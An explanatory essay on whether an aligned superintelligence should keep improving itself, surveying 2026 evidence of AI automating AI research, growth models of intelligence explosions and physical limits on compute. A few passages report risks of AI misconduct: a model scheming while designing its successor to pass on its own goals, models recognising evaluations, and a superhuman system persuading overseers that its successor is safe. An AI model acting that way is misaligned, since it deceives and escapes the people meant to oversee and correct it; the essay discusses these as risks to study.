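# After alignment: whether a superintelligence should keep improving itself, and where the process could safely stop

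## What is left to decide once a superintelligence is aligned?

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best people, and large organisations of people, at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses the comparison with organisations, which sets the bar well above matching one clever person. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. A system would qualify if it could do all of a drug company's research work, from reading the literature to arguing with the regulator, better than the company's thousands of staff, and then do as well at tax law or bridge design.

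Much of the work on the safety of such systems concerns alignment. An AI system is aligned if its goals match what the people it serves want, or would want on reflection. Suppose a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list. An aligned system looks for ways to treat patients sooner, while a misaligned one might remove the hardest cases from the list. The hospital may never have written a rule against that, but any manager who saw it would object, so it isn't what the hospital would want on reflection.

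Alignment is unsolved. If somebody solves it and has a superintelligence with good goals, they will almost immediately have to decide whether to let it build something more capable than itself.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. A successor can be a new model or a changed copy of the old one. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the example of each version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, building the next without human involvement.

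Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Some apply it whenever AI contributes anything to the next model, and others keep it for systems that do the whole job alone, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). In the broader sense, it has gone on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. So when someone claims that self-improvement has begun, it helps to ask how much of the work people still do. "Full" recursive self-improvement usually means that people do none of it.

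### From Good's machine to a research loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good considered an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than people at intellectual work. Because designing machines is itself intellectual work, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning self-improvement in which each gain comes faster than the one before. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), traces the subject to this passage.

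I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion is too strong. The easy ideas may run out, so each improvement could take longer than the last. We need growth models and measurements, not just Good's argument, to tell whether the gains would speed up or fade.

The idea stayed abstract for half a century. Stuart Russell gave it a short section in his book *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that researchers were only beginning to understand how to analyse simple decision-making systems, let alone machines that design their own successors. By 2026, startups such as Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence were pursuing it as a business.

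Ideas about how an AI would improve itself to superintelligence have changed. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford and author of *The Precipice*, describes an older view developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that view, a single program repeatedly improves itself by rewriting its own source code, and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Whoever starts the program gets only one attempt, so they have to specify human values perfectly beforehand.

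Companies are building a gradual loop in which thousands of researchers work with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and very large amounts of computing power. The agents take over the coding and simple experiments first, and perhaps more of the research later. Ord notes that coding may not be what limits progress, since someone must also decide which experiments are worth running and come up with new designs.

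Ord thinks the gradual loop is somewhat safer, because people can stay involved, notice failures and correct them. The loop also gives people many chances to stop it, since it needs data centres, engineers and a decision to start each large training run, while the single program offers no obvious moment to step in. But AI may speed up research on capabilities more than research on alignment, leaving people less prepared for any given level of ability than they would otherwise have been. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to speed up training as much as would be possible.

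### How far the loop had closed by late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in June 2026, is the fullest early account of the loop from the inside. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

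Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the gain using several standard economic models. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than double each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

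A test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases gives a cleaner measurement. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

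The 52x speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and it does not mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between people and successive models is more reliable than the multiple, because they all started from the same code. Within a year, the models went from roughly matching what a person achieves in a working day to far exceeding it. But the task has a fixed goal and is scored on speed, which makes it about as favourable to an AI system as research gets.

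Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open-ended task in AI safety, to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy.

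So as of June people still decided what was worth doing, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Researchers call this taste, and Anthropic also tried to measure it. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That second result, reported in a footnote, is better evidence than the headline figure about whether a model could replace a good researcher.

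Later evidence shows AI doing more of the work, but still under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, grades the company's own research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area.

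METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results of an 11-week investigation. Since October 2025, scores on a composite of many benchmarks had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still ran the process and used AI mainly as a research assistant. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, summarised the finding in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders have to take much of this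 on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Pachocki, by contrast, attributes the steep improvement during 2026 in how well OpenAI's models predict text mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The two companies measured different things, so both accounts could be right.

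In a 2026 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from one prompt, and when asked for improvements it tried a range of them, some successfully. The resulting model was poor, largely because ordinary users get so little computing power. So AI can already carry out the steps of building a model, but we don't yet know whether it can build one better than itself.

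### Why good goals do not settle the matter

If the loop closes and the system running it is aligned, there are still several reasons to doubt that people can leave the rest to the system. The simplest is that alignment is a property of one particular system. People gain some grounds for trusting a model by training it, testing it and watching it work, but most of those grounds do not carry over to its successor, which is a different and more capable system. The grounds may even weaken with each step. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models improve, and expects models to recognise more often that somebody is testing them.

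If one system in a line of successors is misaligned, every later one could be too. Ord's example is a GPT-8 that schemes while it designs GPT-9 and so passes on its own objectives. An aligned system could also misjudge what its successor will do, since having good goals does not guarantee skill at instilling them in something cleverer. Anthropic treats this as the part of the future it is least certain about. Its models might find better alignment methods than people have, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one successor to the next, growing more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

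Some researchers hope to hand the problem to AI by automating alignment research. Conitzer objects that if people automate it fully, building the system they put in charge is the last alignment work they ever do, so they have to get it right. Conitzer would still prefer some automated alignment research to none if the self-improvement loop is going to start anyway.

The decision also depends on other developers. Aligning one company's system does not change the goals of another's, and a company that stops alone mostly changes which company leads. This is why Anthropic ties its own willingness to pause to others verifiably doing the same. People with an aligned system might want it to keep improving only to stay ahead of a worse one, even while wishing that everyone would stop.

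Even with no rivals, "do what we want" leaves open how much capability people want. A hospital that wants shorter waiting lists has not said whether the system shortening them should be ten times or a million times as capable as its staff. People who have thought about this disagree. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group whose task was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because they could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were modest, such as fixing the world's software vulnerabilities first. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems, or some guarantee that the AI at the end of the process would not launch probes and claim most of the universe for itself.

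Conitzer's explanation is that the participants were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind a stronger version of today's AI, confined mostly to computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow, and others a system whose thinking people could not follow at all. In that last case, an aligned system could not decide what to do just by asking people what they want. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey, since a dog has preferences about dinner but no useful opinion on a choice like that.

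### Will it stop, can people stop it, should it stop?

People often confuse three questions about a superintelligence's self-improvement: whether the improvement will stop by itself, whether people can stop it, and whether it should stop. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Whether self-improvement will stop by itself depends on technology and resources. Capability might approach a ceiling, or its growth might only slow down. Anthropic acknowledges that its rising curves may turn out to be S-shaped, but thinks this is unlikely to happen soon because none has started to flatten. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions usually slow runaway growth in finite systems, but that nobody knows at what point they would start to slow AI research. Even if there is a natural ceiling, people would still have to decide where to stop, because the ceiling could be far above the point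 they would have preferred. Genewein and colleagues also describe three other routes to superintelligence, which are scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and combining many AI systems into large collectives. These would remain open even if self-improvement were halted.

Whether people can stop the process depends on engineering and politics. At present they have control over it, since they choose its direction and approve its results, but that control is under pressure. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a bottleneck gives people a reason to review less. Approval can also become a formality. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever overrule an opaque program that has labelled the defendant high-risk. Judges already tend to defer to fairly simple systems in a setting they know well, and people would find it harder to resist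 a superhuman system arguing that its still more capable successor is safe.

Whether a superintelligence should stop improving itself is a question about values, which measurements of growth or control can't answer. What people can stop depends partly on what they have decided they should stop, so the question matters even though people sometimes dismiss it because they think nobody could stop the process. Ord's example is human cloning, which hardly anyone attempts, even without an inspector in every laboratory, because most researchers think it is wrong.

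Anthropic mentions the possibility that models could be wise enough to halt development themselves. Relying on an aligned superintelligence to know when to stop would work only if it judged its successor correctly and its rivals stopped too.

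## Does self-improvement speed up, slow down or level off?

Self-improvement speeds up only if the designers improve faster than designing the next system gets harder. Economists have a simple model for comparing the two rates.

### The model at its simplest

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips does with the software of the day. If S doubles, a data centre that could run a thousand AI researchers can run two thousand equally good ones. Let R be all the research effort that anyone has put into the software so far. One number, r, the returns to research, connects them:

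S = R^r

r is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples the efficiency. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the efficiency.

If AI does all of the research on a fixed set of chips, the research done each month rises in proportion to S, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Their research then improves the software further.

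Suppose r is 1.2. To double S, total research effort has to grow about 1.78-fold (2 to the power 1/1.2), so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last (1.78 / 2 = 0.89). If the first takes six months, the second takes a little over five. The times keep shrinking by the same proportion, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first, or about four and a half years.

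When r is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency needs 2.38 times as much research as the last. That research goes only twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 19% longer. Growth keeps slowing but never stops, and under the formula efficiency eventually reaches any finite level. When r is exactly 1, the research needed for each doubling grows as fast as the workforce, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

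| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 3 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 12 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 500 years |

The top rows look much alike at first, so an observer with noisy measurements of only two or three doublings would struggle to tell an explosion from steady growth. No fixed value of r in the formula produces a ceiling. Growth levels off only if r falls towards zero as the software nears some physical limit, so a low r today would not show that a limit is close.

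The infinite number of doublings should not be taken literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord argues that growth towards a vertical line is harder to get than the economists' models suggest, because they neglect the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one system to the successor it builds. Growth can approach a vertical line only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

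If each generation instead takes at least three months, because a training run takes that long, growth is still faster than exponential when r is 1.2. In the long run, each generation adds about 20% more doublings than the one before, but efficiency stays finite at every date. Ord considers this kind of growth important and neglected. Supervisors could check the process every three months, but they would face a bigger jump each time.

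### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. In the model so far, research doubles whenever the number of AI researchers doubles, as if experiments used no computing power.

The usual fix gives AI labour a weight, a, between 0 and 1, and gives computing power the rest. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies research output by 2 to the power a, or 1.41 when a is 0.5. Growth then explodes only if r times a exceeds 1, so with a at 0.5, r must be above 2. At the r of 1.2 that led to an explosion in the earlier example, each doubling still needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but research is only 1.41 times as fast, so the doubling takes 26% longer.

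A large part of the dispute is therefore how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by fitting two versions of a standard economic formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could substitute for computing power in one version, but not in the other, which took account of how large the leading models had become. In that version, a shortage of computing power held research back however many researchers there were.

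The two versions differ because it is unclear what counts as an experiment. If a small model is good enough for testing an idea, better software reduces the compute each test needs, so the same chips can run more tests every year. If an idea can only be tested at close to full scale, a useful test needs more compute with each generation of models. Researchers do both kinds of work, and data from four companies over a decade are too limited to show which kind dominates.

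### Estimates of r

The obvious way to estimate r is to divide the number of times software efficiency doubled over some past period by the number of times total research effort doubled. Six doublings of efficiency for five doublings of effort gives an r of 1.2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) applied this reasoning to past progress in AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the research. Later that year, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about 1.2 as their central guess for r, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They then ran their model many times with different inputs. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace took less than one year, and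 in about 20%, more than ten years' worth did.

That range of r covers both speeding up and slowing down. At 3.6, each doubling takes 39% less time than the last, and all the doublings together take two and a half times as long as the first. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the one before. The 60% summarizes the researchers' own uncertainty about the inputs and is not a measured frequency.

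The estimates of r remain so imprecise for several reasons. Historical research effort is hard to measure, since a headcount gives a brilliant researcher and a new hire equal weight. The numbers of researchers and computers grew over the same years, so it is hard to separate their contributions. And r describes research done by humans, at levels of ability that AI systems have now passed, so it may not stay constant.

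In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They break the overall feedback into separate effects and ask whether together these are strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoid relying on any single number, and they call their paper's calibration very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much an increase in a model's capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and the whole loop depends on that effect.

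Whitfill and Cunningham also list ways in which an acceleration could slow down or stop. Data might run short, as might computing power for training models, running them or doing experiments. The models might also improve mostly in abilities that don't help with research. Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

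### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct way to find out is to check whether progress has sped up at a company where AI already does much of the work. METR investigated this at Anthropic and found benchmark scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder as it goes on and past progress had relied heavily on ever more computing power. Something else would have had to grow a great deal to make up for both. After seeing the internal data, most of those who worked on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier pace, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards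 Potential RSI in 2027*.

The benchmark figure depends on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under METR's alternative choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

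The evidence for acceleration also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with released models alone, one could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in the trend. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic had trained three of these between July and October, The Indian Express reported.

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used four measures of capability to date the acceleration to around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. People invented that method, so this part of the speed-up could have happened without AI improving AI.

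One of Epoch AI's four measures, a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on work under such tight limits. METR similarly worries that its own measure may overstate gains on other tasks, because it covers tasks with easily checked answers. But METR also thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

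Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't make an equally faster company. In a May 2026 review, METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

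Still, putting the poll into the model shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI really had multiplied research labour by 12, and that this alone had doubled the pace. Then 12 to the power a equals 2, so a is about 0.28, and an explosion would need r above 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. If labour had only tripled, a would be 0.63 and the threshold would drop to about 1.6. So the more staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, the lower the true threshold for an explosion. This rough calculation attributes the whole doubling to AI labour, but it shows why bad survey data are an obstacle here.

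Even a clear doubling of the pace of progress would not settle whether self-improvement will keep accelerating. In the model, a one-off boost to research effort speeds up progress at once, but the extra speed fades as the total of past effort catches up. An explosion requires each gain in efficiency to lead to the next one at least as quickly. A year of faster progress could happen in either case. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

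Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the company might already have passed 2. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator stood at 1.97. The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses a dramatic acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed that line, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

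### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's evidence comes from a simpler measurement. Before a model learns to chat or to reason at length, its developers train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly it predicts on average. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on code from its developer's own codebase that OpenAI had kept out of training. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, this means the model's uncertainty about each token was about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. At a loss of 0.76, where OpenAI's models began producing major results in mathematics, the equivalent is 2.1 options.

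Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the 13 models in OpenAI's record by release date and fitted two straight lines. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The curve may bend because OpenAI cleared a backlog of human research, rather than because AI has started to speed up pretraining research, which is the more obvious explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, suggests this. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. The curve would bend just where it does if OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two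 years of human ideas at once and used the computing power it had built up in the meantime. In that case, the faster progress would end once the backlog was used up.

This fits Pachocki's explanation that long-term research and investment in computing caused most of the change. It also fits the flat stretch before the bend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages of training. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore doesn't mean a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

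OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its record may not correct for this. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small.

The loss curve would also be a poor way to tell whether progress is levelling off. Some of the text is unpredictable even in principle, which sets a floor on the loss, but OpenAI doesn't know how much of the text that is. The curve has to flatten as models approach the floor, but Pachocki expects each small gain there to bring a larger leap in ability, so models could be improving very rapidly while the curve looks flat.

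### Research without an answer key

Benchmarks and loss curves measure how well a system does on things that can be checked. Research also has stretches where nobody can check anything yet, and a study from the summer of 2026 tested AI agents on those. In its "shadow evaluations", agents were given the research questions from papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design the experiments, run them and write up the results. The scientists who wrote the original papers then judged the agents' work and rejected it.

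In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports that the agents could build the engineering around an experiment but could not choose a sensible set of hypotheses or decide "what evidence would settle a research question". They also kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed, even when they received feedback.

A scientist who has already answered a question one way may judge someone else's answer harshly. The test also used agents from mid-2026, which later models have outperformed on most tests. But the test was easy in one respect, because people had already picked questions worth asking. The failures also match what Anthropic found in its own research sessions, where a model's suggestion rarely beat that of a researcher who was on the right track.

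Salvaggio thinks the cause is how developers train these systems. Much of the recent progress in code and mathematics came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. A loop built on this method needs a checker at every step, but no checker can tell whether a research direction is promising, at least not in time to be useful. Salvaggio adds that many copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so doubling the copies may less than double the research, which would lower the value of a.

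### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the rise of cheap solar power well before most people, made the sceptical case in a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects it to eventually improve itself without people. But he calculates from the best current data that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

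In the model above, r times a would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2, while self-sustaining growth requires a value of 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling would last 60 to 70% longer than the one before if people added no new chips or effort of their own. Naam still expects very fast progress because companies keep adding both.

The evidence comes largely from inside the companies. OpenAI recorded how often its models finished real research tasks without human help, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded alone only 86% of the time. The longest tasks they could do with 80% reliability would take a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were close to the average for the year so far. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, the equivalent figure for the best models was several hours. Naam also points to Anthropic's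 records, in which Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but never did it entirely alone.

In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added newer figures of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an allowance for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times too high. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff, was more than 100 times too high, and the gap had widened since June.

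METR's own work supports the suspicion of benchmarks. Its *Notes* reports that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests. Naam also doubts that the acceleration at Anthropic tells us much about the loop, and attributes part of it to the company catching up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster, because a company can also spend on staff, data and running its models.

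Some of the gap in task lengths comes from differences in how the tasks are timed and chosen. METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. At OpenAI, specialists set the tasks. Researchers may also hand over vaguer work as the tools improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. Naam grants that the comparison isn't like for like, but many such adjustments would be needed to close a 33-fold gap.

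Naam's task data are good evidence that AI can't yet do the whole job, but much weaker evidence about how strong the loop would be once it can. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a project instantly and people do the last tenth at their old speed. The project goes ten times as fast, and better AI can't speed it up further unless it takes over some of the remaining work. Automating all of that work would remove the limit. Measurements taken before then would make the loop look weak, even if it became strong afterwards. To predict what would happen after full automation, Naam has to rely on diminishing returns, and estimates of those are as uncertain as estimates of r.

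Other researchers are less certain. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) reports that, based on the group's own work and its reading of others', it is "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly after automating all of AI research, or at least that the known bottlenecks don't clearly prevent it. Epoch AI's doubts are about a later step, from very capable AI to exotic new technology.

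OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when important results suddenly began to come out one after another with a new base model. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have a history of overlooking simple ideas for years. A mathematical proof can be tested without a data centre, and he concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which brings the argument back to the weight a.

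Mowshowitz thinks the trend points to full self-improvement in under a year. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's records and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend curves that measure how much of the work AI does, and the remaining work is the part that proved hardest in the shadow evaluations. Such a curve can level off near the end, as the easy tasks run out.

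Smith, who published Naam's essay, says he is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice. Even without one, Smith expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects before long and to look "godlike" by 2040. Similarly, in the table earlier in this section, there is no explosion when r is 0.8, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in about 12 years on the same chips.

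## How high is the ceiling, and would reaching it give time to plan?

The economists' growth formula has no ceiling, but chips, power supplies and algorithms all have limits. If those limits are close, a self-improving system will soon reach them, and people can work out what to do next once its progress stalls. If they are far off, most of the change will come before any plateau.

Researchers measure the distance to the ceiling in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. A company with ten times the chips and software ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. The possible gains are so large that researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude is a thousandfold gain, and 12 is a trillionfold gain.

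### The room left above today's systems

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is a rough research note from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI. It covers only the physical limits on software, chip technology and the number of chips, and leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

Forethought estimates how far software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. It puts the computing a person's brain does while learning over a lifetime at 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and it projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If an operation in the model is worth about as much as one in the brain, the model needs 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a person does, so software efficiency could improve by at least that factor.

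Learning could be even more efficient than it is in the human brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives studying, they have to share ideas through language, and evolution searches blindly. Davidson and Houlden guess that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 12. Nobody has measured any of this, since the 4 to 10 come largely from asking people how much they thought there was to gain, and the 10^29 figure is a projection. With 10^27 in its place, the same reasoning would give 10 orders of magnitude instead of 12.

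For chips, the estimate comes from physics. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information, and it allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for the steps in between. The best possible efficiency is then:

3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

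Chips reached about 10^13 when Forethought made its estimate. The gap to the limit is a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought reports as roughly 6. Current ways of making chips could close only about two of these orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go past the limit if anyone can make it work.

The number of chips ultimately depends on energy. AI chips used about 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI chips 300,000-fold, a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output would add another nine, for a total of 14.

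Software alone offers about 12 orders of magnitude, and adding chip technology brings the total to 18. Adding chip production as well brings it to 23 on Earth, or 32 using the sun's entire output. The energy figures are the most certain, because astronomers know how much energy the sun gives off, though Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to build the structures needed to capture it. The software figure is the least certain, but a self-improving system could make software improvements first, since better code needs no new factories.

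### How long the software room would last

The time it takes to use up 12 orders of magnitude depends on the yearly gain in software efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They worked out how much capability rises with training compute within three families of LLaMA models, where the software stays the same, and attributed the leading models' remaining gains to better software. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

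Other estimates are both lower and higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16 to 60. The MIRI paper measures how quickly developers become more efficient at matching a capability level that someone has already reached. Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader.

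| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Basis | Time to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | about 40 years |
| 6 times | central estimate, Ho and colleagues | about 15 years |
| 16 times | low end, MIRI | about 10 years |
| 60 times | high end, MIRI | about 7 years |
| 6 times, at ten times the pace | hypothetical, if AI sped up the research tenfold | about 18 months |

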